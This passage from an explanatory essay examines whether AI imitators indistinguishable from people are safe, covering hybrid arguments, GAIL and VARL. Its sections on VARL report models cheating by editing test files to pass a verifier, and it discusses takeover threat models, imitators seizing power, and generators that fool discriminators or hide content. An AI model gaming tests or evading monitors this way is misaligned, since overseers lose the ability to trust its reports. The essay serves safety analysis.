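The same sum appears inside a single long task. Irpan (2016) noticed it in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's decisions. In his hybrids, the program decides the first i steps and the expert decides the rest, so neighboring hybrids differ in who takes one step. The harm from changing that step depends on whether the expert can recover afterward. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each of which goes well or badly, and the program departs from the expert's choice with probability 0.001 at each step. If the expert can always recover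 within five bad steps, the program adds at most 1,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 5 bad steps on average. If a single wrong move can spoil everything after it, the limit is 0.001 × (1,000 + 999 + … + 1), or about 500. The proof Irpan describes excludes such cases by assuming that no single mistake in the task is fatal.

### Why the observer must be able to play the other parties

In step 3 of the proof, the distinguisher needed an AI conversation and a human conversation to place around the unknown one. For a billion uses, it needs up to a billion conversations, all obtained within its computation limit. If 𝒟 allows an hour of computing and simulating a conversation takes a minute, the argument covers only about sixty conversations.

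When the observer cannot produce these samples, the argument can fail completely. Goldreich and Meyer (1996), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, prove that there is a source that no algorithm can tell from true randomness with one sample, but that can be told apart with two. The source has very few possible outputs. A single output looks random to any observer who doesn't know the list, but outputs soon repeat. Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, extend this from one and two samples to k and k + 1. In the simplest case, the source is a secret straight line that always crosses the vertical axis in a known half of the range. Each sample is a random point on the line, and an observer who doesn't know the line cannot efficiently tell one such point from a random point in the plane. With two points, the observer can draw the line and check where it crosses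 the axis. For k samples, they replace the line with a curve that takes k + 1 points to determine.

A fleet of AIs could behave in the same way without anyone intending it. For example, the accountant might make up a random reference number for each session, while every copy of the AI uses the same one. No single transcript looks odd, but two are enough to expose the AI. The definition therefore has to give the observer access to the AI, so that it can run the AI more than once and notice the repeated number.

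Goldreich and Sudan name two situations in which the step from one sample to many is valid. Either efficient programs can generate samples from both sources, or the observers are circuits, which may have samples built into them. The observer can run an AI as often as they like, but no program is known to generate the accountant's behavior, and if one existed, the firm would have little need for the definition. The observer could instead have a library of her past transcripts. That works for documents but not for conversations, because the observer can't ask a transcript new questions and would need the accountant herself, or many people like her, on call.

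Roko's essay takes the argument furthest, replacing everyone with influence over the world one by one. It treats each copy as indistinguishable from the original, so there are no tolerances to add up. With a positive tolerance and eight billion replacements, keeping the total difference below 1 percent would require an ε of about 10⁻¹² per person. A commenter objected that copies which are perfect individually might behave unexpectedly as a group, just as adding grains of sand one at a time eventually causes an avalanche. Roko replied that piles from the same well-mixed batch all fall within the same distribution. If the copies are exact, he is right by the hybrid argument. At each replacement, the detector includes all the copies already in place, so an avalanche would reveal the latest copy. If the copies are inexact, the eight billion small differences that the definition allows can add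 up to an avalanche.

Each replacement also changes the situations in which the next AI must match the person it replaces. By the time the firm replaces its last accountant, all her colleagues are AIs. The argument works at that step only if the AI matches what she would do in that office, and the firm has no transcripts of her working with only AI colleagues.

### Rare disasters

The guarantee can fail even without repetition. Suppose a control-room operator at a chemical plant causes an explosion on one shift in a billion, and the plant replaces her with an imitator at ε = 10⁻⁴. The transfer bound allows the imitator an explosion probability of up to 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴ per shift, which is 100,001 times hers.

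Such an imitator could act as the operator would on all but one in ten thousand shifts, when it opens the wrong valve. Similarly, an AI that misdirects one payment in a hundred meets a tolerance of 0.01. Over ten thousand shifts, the expected number of explosions is one with the imitator and 0.00001 with the operator.

The same tolerance works well for common events. If the operator makes a minor logging error on 5 percent of her shifts, the imitator does so on between 4.99 and 5.01 percent. The tolerance is a fixed amount for every probability, so it is small compared with 5 percent but far larger than one in a billion. This is a problem because people choose careful operators for their low probability of disaster.

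An imitator can omit precautions in the same way. Suppose the operator presses the emergency stop on one shift in 50,000. An imitator that never presses it differs from her with probability 0.00002, well within the tolerance, so a system that cannot handle emergencies can satisfy the definition.

ε would have to be 10⁻⁹ to guarantee that the imitator causes explosions at most twice as often as the operator, and no practical number of trials could confirm an ε that small. Limiting the ratio of their explosion probabilities would address the problem directly, but that is a stricter standard than indistinguishability.

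### Longer keys and larger models

Cryptographers use the same additive definition and hybrid argument, but neither problem troubles them much. If the best attack on a cipher is to guess its key, each additional key bit halves the attacker's advantage. A billion uses multiply the bound by about 2³⁰, which 30 more bits offset. The bound also stays useful for rare events. With an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ in the ideal system has probability at most 10⁻⁹ + 3 × 10⁻³⁹ in the real one.

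All this takes the honest user little computation. The standard cipher AES scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Those 40 percent more rounds square the number of keys an attacker would have to try. This security depends on unproved assumptions about what attackers can compute, but under them the designer can choose ε.

No known setting does this for the imitation of people. In 2016, Taylor et al. asked which human imitation tasks allow any statistical guarantee, and they knew of no work that had applied existing techniques to the question. The closest equivalent to a key length so far is probably the model size in Cao and Vempala's theorem about language models.

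Cao and Vempala consider a model that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of text. The human reference is in effect everyone who wrote the text. The distinguisher sees an opening passage from the text followed by k more tokens, and must tell whether those k tokens come from the text or from the model. If some distinguisher has an advantage of α, making the model less likely to produce the continuations it flags lowers the model's average prediction error per token by at least α²/4k. A slightly larger model could incorporate that correction. So if training a slightly larger model lowers the error by less than ε²/4k, we can conclude, without having to find or even imagine any distinguisher, that none of the size considered has an advantage above ε.

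For windows of 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, the threshold ε²/4k is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For ε = 10⁻⁶, it is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, an improvement far too small to detect in training. The theorem's bound on the size of the model grows as 1/ε⁴, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the bound by 10¹⁶. The bound on running time has 1/ε² in the exponent. By contrast, making ε a million times smaller for a cipher takes 20 more bits of key.

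These are upper bounds, and a real model might reach a given ε with far fewer resources. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible error for each model size, which practical training doesn't ensure. It also covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models. Its guarantee does not weaken as documents get longer, but only because the distinguisher judges one window at a time and every window follows a genuine passage. In use, a model continues from its own earlier output. A guarantee for a whole 100,000-token document would again have to add up the tolerances for its thousand 100-token windows.

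## The argument that a faithful human imitator is safe

Even a careful operator has some chance of blowing up a chemical plant, so an AI that matches her behavior has the same chance. But nobody has ever taken control of the world and let everyone die, which is the worst outcome people fear from AI. An AI that did so would be distinguishable from every person who has lived.

### An event with no human precedent

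Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitation learner, a program that learns to copy human actions, would probably not cause or allow human extinction. Suppose such a program gained total control over humanity, so that nobody could resist it, and then caused or allowed extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had. The program would therefore be easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner probably imitates people well.

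The transfer bound gives the same result. Let E be the event that the agent takes over the world and lets humanity die out. If a human has practically zero probability of bringing about E, an ε-indistinguishable AI brings it about with probability at most about ε. Recognizing E takes little computation, so even a weak class of distinguishers includes one that detects it, as long as the transcript is long enough to contain E.

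Cohen and Hutter don't propose a value for ε. Their confidence in imitation is based on what the training rewards. An imitation learner improves only by getting closer to the human, whereas a reinforcement learner, which learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward, can improve by finding plans that no human would think of. They expect that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner that plans over the long term could make human extinction likely.

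They illustrate the difference with a common objection to worries about AI, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to work out what people want. The objection fails for a reinforcement learner, which may know what people want and still choose whatever earns the most reward. But an imitation learner's only task is to choose the action a human would. To go wrong by planning too well, it would have to be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell a human's plan from an optimal one.

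Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments that imitation learning will lead to extinction, most of which involve a hidden goal-seeking subroutine that takes over the imitator. They conclude that anyone who makes such an argument must justify each step carefully.

The argument covers only pure imitation. Developers of current chatbots start by training a model to predict human text, which is imitation, but they usually go on to train it with reinforcement learning, so the result is no longer just an imitator. A similar problem arises if the AI has to learn on the job. A new accountant gets better over months, and if developers add another learning method to her imitator so that it can improve too, they need a new safety argument for the combination. The distinction matters for policy because Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without heavily burdening imitation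 learners.

### What an exact copy inherits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, accepts a version of the argument when the imitation is perfect. In a critique of Christiano's plans for building AI out of human imitators, he concedes that an exact imitation of a person has exactly that person's alignment properties, and so is as trustworthy as the person. He says he would more or less trust Christiano with the keys to the universe and expect to get them back.

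His reason concerns side effects that nobody tests for. Suppose engineers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check whether a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as manipulate the computer's memory so that it sends out cellphone signals. An AI trained only to pass the check might write programs with any number of hidden side effects. An exact copy of a human programmer would add them only as often as she would.

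Yudkowsky makes this concession only for exact copies, not for an AI that merely fools human judges. He also thinks it is harder to match a person exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar can't tell from Shusaku's. If he is right, developers will have a dangerous superhuman AI before they have an exact human imitator, and may need the first to build the second. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible, but says his approach doesn't depend on it.

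### Replacing the people who run the world

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* extends the reasoning from one person to the whole world. Roko calls an AI friendly, in the weaker of two senses, if it leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities as continuing with the current system of human government. He then assumes that every person has a possible machine copy that passes the strong form of the Turing test. The proof goes as follows:

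1. Imagine the most accurate possible AI copy of every person on Earth, and put the people in order of authority, starting with somebody like the President of the United States.
2. Replace the first person with his copy and leave everyone else in place. Suppose that some outcome, such as a war within the year, becomes detectably more or less likely.
3. In that case the rest of the world is a detector. Putting an unknown candidate in the president's office and watching for war would help to reveal whether the candidate is the man or the machine. That contradicts the assumption, so no outcome has become detectably more or less likely.
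4. Replace the second person, with the first copy still in office, and repeat the argument. Continue until the copies have replaced everybody with any formal or informal influence.

This is the hybrid argument applied to people instead of conversations. The tolerances of eight billion replacements add up, so ε has to be tiny. The replacement doesn't require removing the president. Roko suggests giving the AIs the information that the people would have received and carrying out the AIs' decisions with, for example, robotic soldiers and police.

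The detector also has to simulate the world. If we assume that a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the essay's lower limit of 10³⁰ operations is enough to simulate about 32 million people for a year. It would be enough for all eight billion only if a brain needed less than about 4 × 10¹² operations a second.

The other version's limit of 10³⁵ operations is enough to simulate everyone in the world, but perhaps not enough times. A detector needs many runs to detect a change in probability. At about 2.5 × 10³² operations a run, this limit allows about 400 runs of the world, 200 with the president and 200 with his copy. That is enough to measure a change in the probability of an event with roughly even odds to within about ten percentage points, so a copy that raised the chance of war from 50 to 55 percent could easily go undetected. Measuring the change to within one point would take about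 40,000 runs, or 10³⁷ operations, a hundred times the limit.

Some of Roko's practical suggestions also go beyond what he proves. He describes the engineering goal as an accurate clone of a human "with various dials for personality, goals and motives". But the proof covers only clones whose dials are left unchanged, since a detector could distinguish a president from a less ambitious version of him. The proof also assumes that people who have not yet been replaced behave as they would have under human government. Many people will behave differently if the real president is still alive and everybody knows that machines command the army.

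Roko believes that making the copies is easier than handling the politics and stopping others from building other kinds of superintelligence. He expects developers to use a slightly superhuman AI to generate carefully controlled training data, then train a smaller, human-level model on it. This could plausibly produce a model that resembles a person, but it is far from obvious that the model would be as precise as the proof requires. Yudkowsky's comparison with Shusaku suggests that the final gains in precision are the hardest.

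Cohen and Hutter need much less precision, because they want to exclude only one event. Their imitator can be clumsy, forgetful or unlike people in many other ways, as long as it resembles them in not taking over the world. The weak point of their argument is therefore how much we can learn about that event from records of human behavior.

### Unable or unwilling

After Vasco Grilo (2024) linked to a preprint of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who agreed with the paper's conclusion criticized its first premise. The commenter pointed out that no human has gained total control over humanity because no human has ever been able to, which leaves open how many would have done it if they could.

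Roughly a hundred billion people have lived, and none has taken over the world. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is very likely below 3/n. If every life counts as a trial, the probability that a person takes over the world is very likely below 3 in 100 billion. But this record does not limit the probability that a person would be willing to do it if given the opportunity, because no one has had the opportunity.

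One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows how much of an imitator's safety comes from a lack of ability. An AI imitates a person writing a story in which a superintelligence conquers the world. They argue that the story will not contain a plan that would work in reality, because no human author could come up with one. This is a good reason to expect a harmless story from an imitator with human abilities, but it is not much evidence of how an author who did have such a plan would behave.

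A defender of the paper replied that very few people want that much power. Somebody with $10 million would not take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion, because safe investments would already provide for their family. The defender also argued that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly, and that people seek power partly to win praise, which nobody would be left to give after human extinction.

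The commenter was not persuaded about the $10 trillion, and would be surprised if fewer than 1 percent of people, or even fewer than 10 percent, wanted to take it if they could do so without others' consent and then keep and spend it. Suppose 10 percent of people would also seize control of the world if they had a safe opportunity. An exact imitator of a randomly chosen person would then do so with a probability of 10 percent, and no distinguisher would have any advantage. With ten such imitators, chosen independently and given one opportunity each, the probability that at least one seizes control is 65 percent. If only 1 percent of people would seize control, that probability is still almost 10 percent.

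Cohen and Hutter's second premise, that very few people would accept human extinction, is stronger. The commenter was also fairly confident that most people would not want to cause it, but stressed that this is a guess about circumstances nobody has ever been in. The closest evidence comes from people with absolute power over a single country. Several of them killed millions of their own subjects, but none is known to have wanted everybody dead. The premise would still allow an imitator that rules the world as a tyrant and keeps its subjects alive.

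The commenter expects imitators to be safe mostly because they will be weak, and thinks weakness is a poor long-term safeguard. The defender expects there to be many imitators, with none far enough ahead to subdue the rest. The same check limits ambitious people in human societies, and it works best if the imitators differ from one another.

### Circumstances that no person has faced

What people would do with enormous power is part of a more general problem. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised it in two December 2018 posts listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and Dai saw no reason to think that human values are any more robust. AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It could also offer them temptations far stronger than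 today's video games, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a blunter description of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a narrow range of inputs.

One reader suggested that gut feelings protect people, for instance by making them reject a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai answered with an example for which nobody's gut feelings have any training. Suppose a game on a very powerful computer accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, or ever intends to resume it? If two identical copies are running, is it acceptable to stop one? Dai argued that always refusing to switch the game off is not safe either, because it could waste resources that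 would do more good elsewhere.

Another participant thought that people can do better than their instincts, because explicit reasoning should let them notice when a situation is strange. Such reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but thought that both can be wrong in the same direction. He suggested that Nazism and cults could be examples of people exploiting this weakness in others, and expected these checks to work less well against more powerful manipulators.

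An imitator in unfamiliar circumstances raises two problems. If it is exact, it will do whatever the person would do, which may be terrible. If its makers know only that it matches the person's recorded behavior, they can't be sure what it will do, because many different programs match the records but behave differently elsewhere. Roko argues that machine learning favors the simplest function that fits the data, and that with enough data this will be the function the brain computes, so the imitator will respond to strange inputs as the person would. If he is right, this solves the second problem but not the first.

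A developer could try to avoid both problems by choosing a more sheltered person as the reference. Dai described a detailed computer emulation of a person's brain, living with others in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, where it wouldn't suddenly gain power or encounter manipulators. He considered this impractical to compute, and suggested that an AI could use what it learns from real people to estimate what the sheltered ones would want. Under the definition, the reference would then be a hypothetical person instead of a real one, with no record for the firm to inspect.

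### Speed and copies

Merely running an imitator on a computer can put it in circumstances its human reference has never faced. Suppose that the accountant's imitator works 1,000 times as fast as she does. If a colleague asks it a question before going home and reads the answer sixteen hours later, the imitator has spent the equivalent of almost two years waiting for a reply, and no transcript records what the accountant would do after that long at her desk without hearing from anyone.

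Collecting the missing transcripts is difficult for the same reason. Her imitator may make thousands of decisions before she can make one. The firm could show her the log of those decisions and ask what she would do next, but she would have time to read only the last hundred or so. The reference would then be a person who, unlike her in her normal work, can't remember most of what she has done and has to work it out from notes.

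Copies cause a different kind of problem, because they can share the same blind spots. Suppose that the accountant misses one fraudulent invoice in a thousand, and that the firm requires a second signature. If the second accountant also misses one in a thousand but has different blind spots, so that their mistakes are independent, one fraud in a million gets past both. Now suppose that the firm replaces both accountants with copies of the first. If what she misses depends on the invoice and not on chance, both copies miss the same invoices, and one fraud in a thousand gets through. That is a thousand times as many as before, even though each copy imitates her perfectly. A forger who finds one invoice that fools her can use it to fool every copy.

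Roko's proof replaces every person with a copy of that same person, which preserves the differences between people. It doesn't cover a firm that copies its best accountant a million times, and a firm that can do this has little reason to copy a million different accountants. Roko defends the usefulness of his criterion by pointing out that "we know what kind of outcomes happen when we put millions of humans together", but we know this only from groups of different people, since there has never been a group of a million identical ones.

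This also weakens the hope that many imitators will hold each other in check. If one person in ten would seize power given the chance, and this depends on character, the probability that at least one of ten copies of a single person would do so is 10 percent, compared with 65 percent for ten people chosen at random. But if one copy would seize power, all ten would, and none would be inclined to stop the others.

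A commenter on Roko's essay proposed using copies of one good person in many roles, including checking at high speed whether other AIs' output is safe. This could be valuable, because a good person's judgment is usually scarce. But if the copies share a blind spot, a harmful output that gets past one will get past all of them, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the output is safe.

### No worse than human government

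If the copies were exact, equally fast and as varied as the people they replace, Roko's proof would imply the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as human government. Another commenter objected that human government is badly aligned with what people want, and that its failures resemble those people fear from AI. The commenter's examples were dictators who refuse to give up power, officials who take bribes, and states that devote resources to absurd or murderous projects. The commenter added that every attempt to design a government without these faults has failed.

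An exact copy of the system would keep all of this. For example, if human leaders have a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war each year, their copies have the same chance, and the risk over a century is 63 percent. The copies would still be friendly by Roko's weaker definition. Roko accepts that a copy may be dangerous if the person is. He replies to a critic that people sometimes kill when they get the opportunity, and that a faithful copy must be exactly as likely to do so.

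Under his stronger definition, an AI is friendly if it scores as well, on any given measure of how well the world is going, as the best possible human team could. The team can have at most ten billion members and roughly Earth's present resources. Its members don't have to exist now, as long as such people are possible. The proof is the same, except that it starts from this ideal team and replaces its members one at a time.

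The proof shows that such a system of AIs is possible, but it doesn't show how to find the team. Nobody has transcripts of people who have never lived, so nobody can check whether a copy matches them. Somebody also has to choose the measure, and the search for the highest-scoring team will favor people who exploit any flaw in it. For example, if the measure counts reported crimes, a team that is good at discouraging reports will score well.

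Roko responds to the complaint about human faults by arguing that anyone who wants to stop AI development is also choosing human government, and probably not the best possible one. He claims only that AI could do at least as well as people would have done without it. He considers that a major achievement because he knows of no other proposal that guarantees it. It would also be a major achievement by the standards of people who think advanced AI will probably be a catastrophe.

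But the weaker definition compares the AIs with whatever human government would really have done, including about AI. If the present leaders would allow a company to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, exact copies of those leaders would allow it too.

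## Training a system until a classifier cannot tell it from a person

Adversarial imitation is a family of methods for training a program, called the policy, to imitate a person. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's behavior from the person's, and the policy improves by learning to fool it.

### The training loop

The best-known method of this kind is GAIL, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). If the firm used it to train an imitator of its accountant, the procedure would be:

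1. Collect demonstrations, which are pairs of an invoice and what she did with it.
2. Run the current policy on invoices and record what it does.
3. Train the discriminator on both sets. Its output D is a number between 0 and 1, and training moves D toward 1 on the policy's decisions and toward 0 on hers.
4. Give the policy a reward of −ln D for each decision, which is larger the more the decision looks like hers, and use reinforcement learning to make the policy earn more.
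5. Return to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when the discriminator does no better than guessing.

For one kind of invoice, the accountant approves 90 percent, queries 8 percent and rejects 2 percent, while the AI approves 85 percent, queries 10 percent and rejects 5 percent. For each action, the best possible discriminator's output, D, is the AI's probability divided by the sum of the AI's and the accountant's. D is therefore 85/175 = 0.49 for an approval, 10/18 = 0.56 for a query and 5/7 = 0.71 for a rejection. The corresponding rewards, −ln D, are 0.72, 0.59 and 0.34, so the policy learns to approve more and reject less. Once the AI's probabilities equal the accountant's, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every action, so changing the policy would not increase its reward.

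Written as a formula, the policy π and the discriminator D play a game over one quantity, which D tries to make large and π tries to make small:

min over π, max over D: E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_H[ln(1 − D(s, a))]

Here s is a situation and a is an action. The first average is over the policy's decisions and the second is over the human's. GAIL can also add a bonus for random behavior, but Ho and Ermon used that bonus on only one of their tasks.

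If D is the best possible discriminator, the quantity equals 2·JSD − ln 4, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The JSD is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their half-and-half mixture. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap. In the invoice example it is about 0.004.

If the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is δ, no distinguisher can have an advantage above √(2δ). For the invoices, this limit is 0.09, and the true maximum is 0.05. To guarantee a tolerance of ε = 0.001 this way, training would have to reduce the JSD to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

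### From linear classifiers to neural networks

The loop is older than GAIL. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to learn highway driving from a person, because people can drive well even if they can't write down how much weight to give a lane change against a safe following distance. They described each moment of driving with a list of features, such as whether the car had just hit something, and assumed that the driver was trying to maximize an unknown weighted sum of these features.

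In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of every policy found so far, which amounts to training a linear classifier to separate the expert from the policies. Reinforcement learning then produces a new policy that scores as high as possible under those weights. The algorithm stops when no weights put the expert ahead by more than ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a limited number of rounds, and that a mixture of the policies then performs within ε of the expert for any weighting of the features.

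The guarantee covers only weighted sums of the chosen features. Suppose speed is the only feature and the expert always drives at 60. A policy that flips a coin before each trip and then drives at either 40 or 80 has the same average speed, so no linear classifier can separate it from the expert. The algorithm can produce a policy like this, because a mixture picks one of its policies at random at the start and follows it to the end.

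Ten years later, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) replaced the linear classifier with a neural network and used the method to generate images. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They prove that the generator ends up reproducing the data exactly if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its best possible state in every round. Their experiments did not meet these conditions, because they trained the discriminator for only one step per round. Training it fully each time would have taken too much computation and made it memorize the examples.

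Ho and Ermon applied the neural discriminator to behavior. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. The "experts" were programs they had trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests don't directly show how well GAIL imitates people. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid task it matched the expert, while behavioral cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each situation, never got above 60 percent. Cloning did better on a task called Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

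GAIL's drawback is that the policy has to practice in its environment. Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the experts. For the warehouse forklift, this means either letting a half-trained policy drive among people or building a simulator, in which case the policy would learn to match the driver in the simulator's version of the warehouse.

Later methods keep the loop but change the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, which changes the divergence that the policy minimizes. AIRL minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to the expert, and FAIRL minimizes it in the other direction. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) used a language model to write and recombine such formulas, and kept the ones whose policies ended up closest to the expert. Training with the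 resulting formula was more stable than with the usual ones, but there is no proof that it converges.

Adversarial training is commonly criticized as unstable. One possible cause is that the discriminator in GAIL trains only against the current policy. The policy can lose a behavior that distinguishes it from the expert, then return to it once the discriminator no longer detects it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids this cycle because it compares the expert with all the earlier policies at once.

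### What a fooled discriminator proves

If training goes well and D is close to 0.5 on every decision, the firm knows that one discriminator has an advantage of about zero, but the definition requires this of every distinguisher in the class 𝒟.

A discriminator can miss differences that don't show in the data it sees. GAIL's discriminator judges one pair of situation and action at a time. Ho and Ermon rely on a theorem that the frequencies of these pairs determine the policy completely, but the theorem covers only policies that choose each action from the current situation alone. People can also base their choices on what they have just done. If the accountant queries exactly one random invoice in every batch of ten, a policy that queries each invoice with probability 0.1 produces the same pair frequencies. But only 39 percent of its batches contain exactly one query, so somebody who reads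 whole batches can tell the two apart with an advantage of 0.61.

A discriminator's size also limits what it can detect. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove that a discriminator with p adjustable parameters has an advantage below ε against a generator that can produce only about p/ε² different outputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This holds however varied the real distribution is. The generator can memorize that many genuine examples and replay them at random. The proof works because networks of a given size can differ from one another in only a limited number of ways, so a large enough random sample gives nearly the right average for all of them at once. With a million parameters and ε = 0.01, roughly ten billion examples would be enough.

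More data doesn't help the discriminator here, because its size limits it. Arora and colleagues also show that a moderately large mixture of generators can produce output that such a discriminator can't distinguish from the target distribution, whatever that distribution is. So the generator can succeed even when the target is far too complicated for it to learn.

A firm might not mind a memorizing imitator much, because every transcript it replays is something the accountant did. The imitator's behavior is less varied than hers, but it includes no new kinds of misbehavior. The more worrying consequence is that the transfer bound doesn't cover a fraud that only a larger network could spot.

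The firm also cannot avoid this problem by measuring the JSD directly. Arora and colleagues show that two finite samples from the same high-dimensional distribution have the largest possible JSD, because almost no point appears in both. With a reasonable number of transcripts, the firm can instead estimate how well discriminators of a given size perform.

A generator can probably fool discriminators much deeper and larger than itself without matching the target distribution. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this on the assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist, meaning generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. For a wide range of target distributions, there are small generator networks with a fixed number of layers that fool every discriminator of polynomial size whose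 output doesn't change too abruptly with its input. Yet their output remains far from the target in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The result holds even with unlimited data and perfect training.

Chen and colleagues also built such a generator from a function Goldreich proposed, and the discriminators they trained could not distinguish its output from uniform randomness.

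A cryptographer would not call this a failure, because these generators satisfy the definition. But it means that even an ideal training run can't show that the policy has learned what the accountant does. It shows at most that no efficient discriminator can find the remaining differences, such as content hidden in ordinary-looking output.

In practice the firm won't know even that. Chen and colleagues also show that it would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity to prove unconditionally that an explicit generator fools fixed-depth networks only slightly larger than the output they examine. So the firm has to rely on failed attempts to tell the policy from the accountant. It can freeze the finished policy, collect new transcripts, and train fresh, larger discriminators on them.

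### Language models

The policy and the discriminator can both be language models, and the discriminator can classify a whole answer instead of a single action.

*GLARE* (Huang, Tan et al., 2026) trains a model to continue meetings. Given the beginning of a transcript and an agenda question, the model writes the rest of the discussion, with every speaker's turns. The data come from 2,207 real meetings, including council sessions and parliamentary committees. A discriminator compares the real continuation with several that the model wrote, and learns to score the real one highest. The discriminator's score is the model's reward.

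Human evaluators compared the results in pairs. The model's average win rate was 0.66 for usefulness and 0.70 for human-likeness, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for a model trained only to predict the human text, the usual alternative. The real continuations still did best on both measures, so the model's text is closer to human text but still distinguishable from it. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method is guaranteed to minimize a divergence.

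The discriminator was deliberately smaller than the model, with about 3 billion parameters against 7 billion. This saves money and is meant to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the model early in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had the same problem in 2014, when a discriminator that confidently rejected every early attempt gave the generator almost no indication of how to improve. Training goes best when the discriminator is about as capable as the model, but the firm wants its final safety check to be as strong as possible, so a discriminator that was good for training is a poor choice for that check.

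Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human-likeness for a different purpose. Developers often train language models with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running tests on code. The model learns to satisfy the verifier, but possibly by strange means. In their method, VARL, the reward for an answer is

reward = (1 if the verifier accepts the answer, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration)

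A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the average discriminator score of those answers. With the best possible discriminator, that average score is at most 0.5, which the model reaches if its passing answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. A model that always passes with an average score of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.30, while a model that passes half the time and imitates perfectly gets 0.25. So VARL's reward can favor a less human-like model if it is sufficiently more accurate.

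Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Demonstrations | Before | With VARL | With the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a Python program | 22,000 human fixes | 50% correct | 65% correct, with small edits | Similar accuracy, but whole programs rewritten |
| Write a story | 25,000 human stories | Beats a human story 2% of the time | 22% | Slightly higher, but in a narrow style |
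| Solve an arithmetic puzzle | 15,000 answers from the AI model o4-mini | 20% correct | 60% correct, 1% cheating | More than 96% cheating |

Another language model served as the "verifier" for the stories, comparing each one with a human-written story. The model trained only on these verdicts wrote in an ominous tone more than half the time, compared with about 10 percent for people.

In the arithmetic task, the model must submit its solution with an unchanged file of tests, but the verifier runs whatever test file it gets, so the model can cheat by editing the tests. During VARL training, cheating briefly rose after about 30 steps and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the model. Using a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point instead left cheating above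 96 percent. Adding the verifier's and discriminator's rewards instead of multiplying them also did worse on this task, because an edited test file still earned the verifier's half of the reward.

Their explanation accounts for only part of the fall in cheating. o4-mini cheats in 10 percent of the demonstrations, so an exact imitator would also cheat 10 percent of the time. Once the model cheats less than that, a perfect discriminator would count cheating as evidence of a demonstration and so reward it. The trained model cheats 1 percent of the time, which is better than its reference, and a distinguisher that checks for edited tests could tell the two apart with an advantage of 0.09.

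Damani and colleagues also restrict the discriminator's input. For stories, it gets a short description of plot, style and tone, because a discriminator that read the full text relied on length, and story length then swung wildly during training. For code and arithmetic, it gets the final answer but not the reasoning that the model writes first. This makes training more stable, but the discriminator's reward does not encourage the model to reason as a person would.

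*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), notes that an imitator is generally not supposed to outperform its expert. A verifier removes that limit, so the transfer bound no longer applies. VARL's results suggest that a discriminator can discourage some kinds of cheating that a verifier misses, but they don't show that the finished model is as safe as a person.

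### When the imitator cannot match the person

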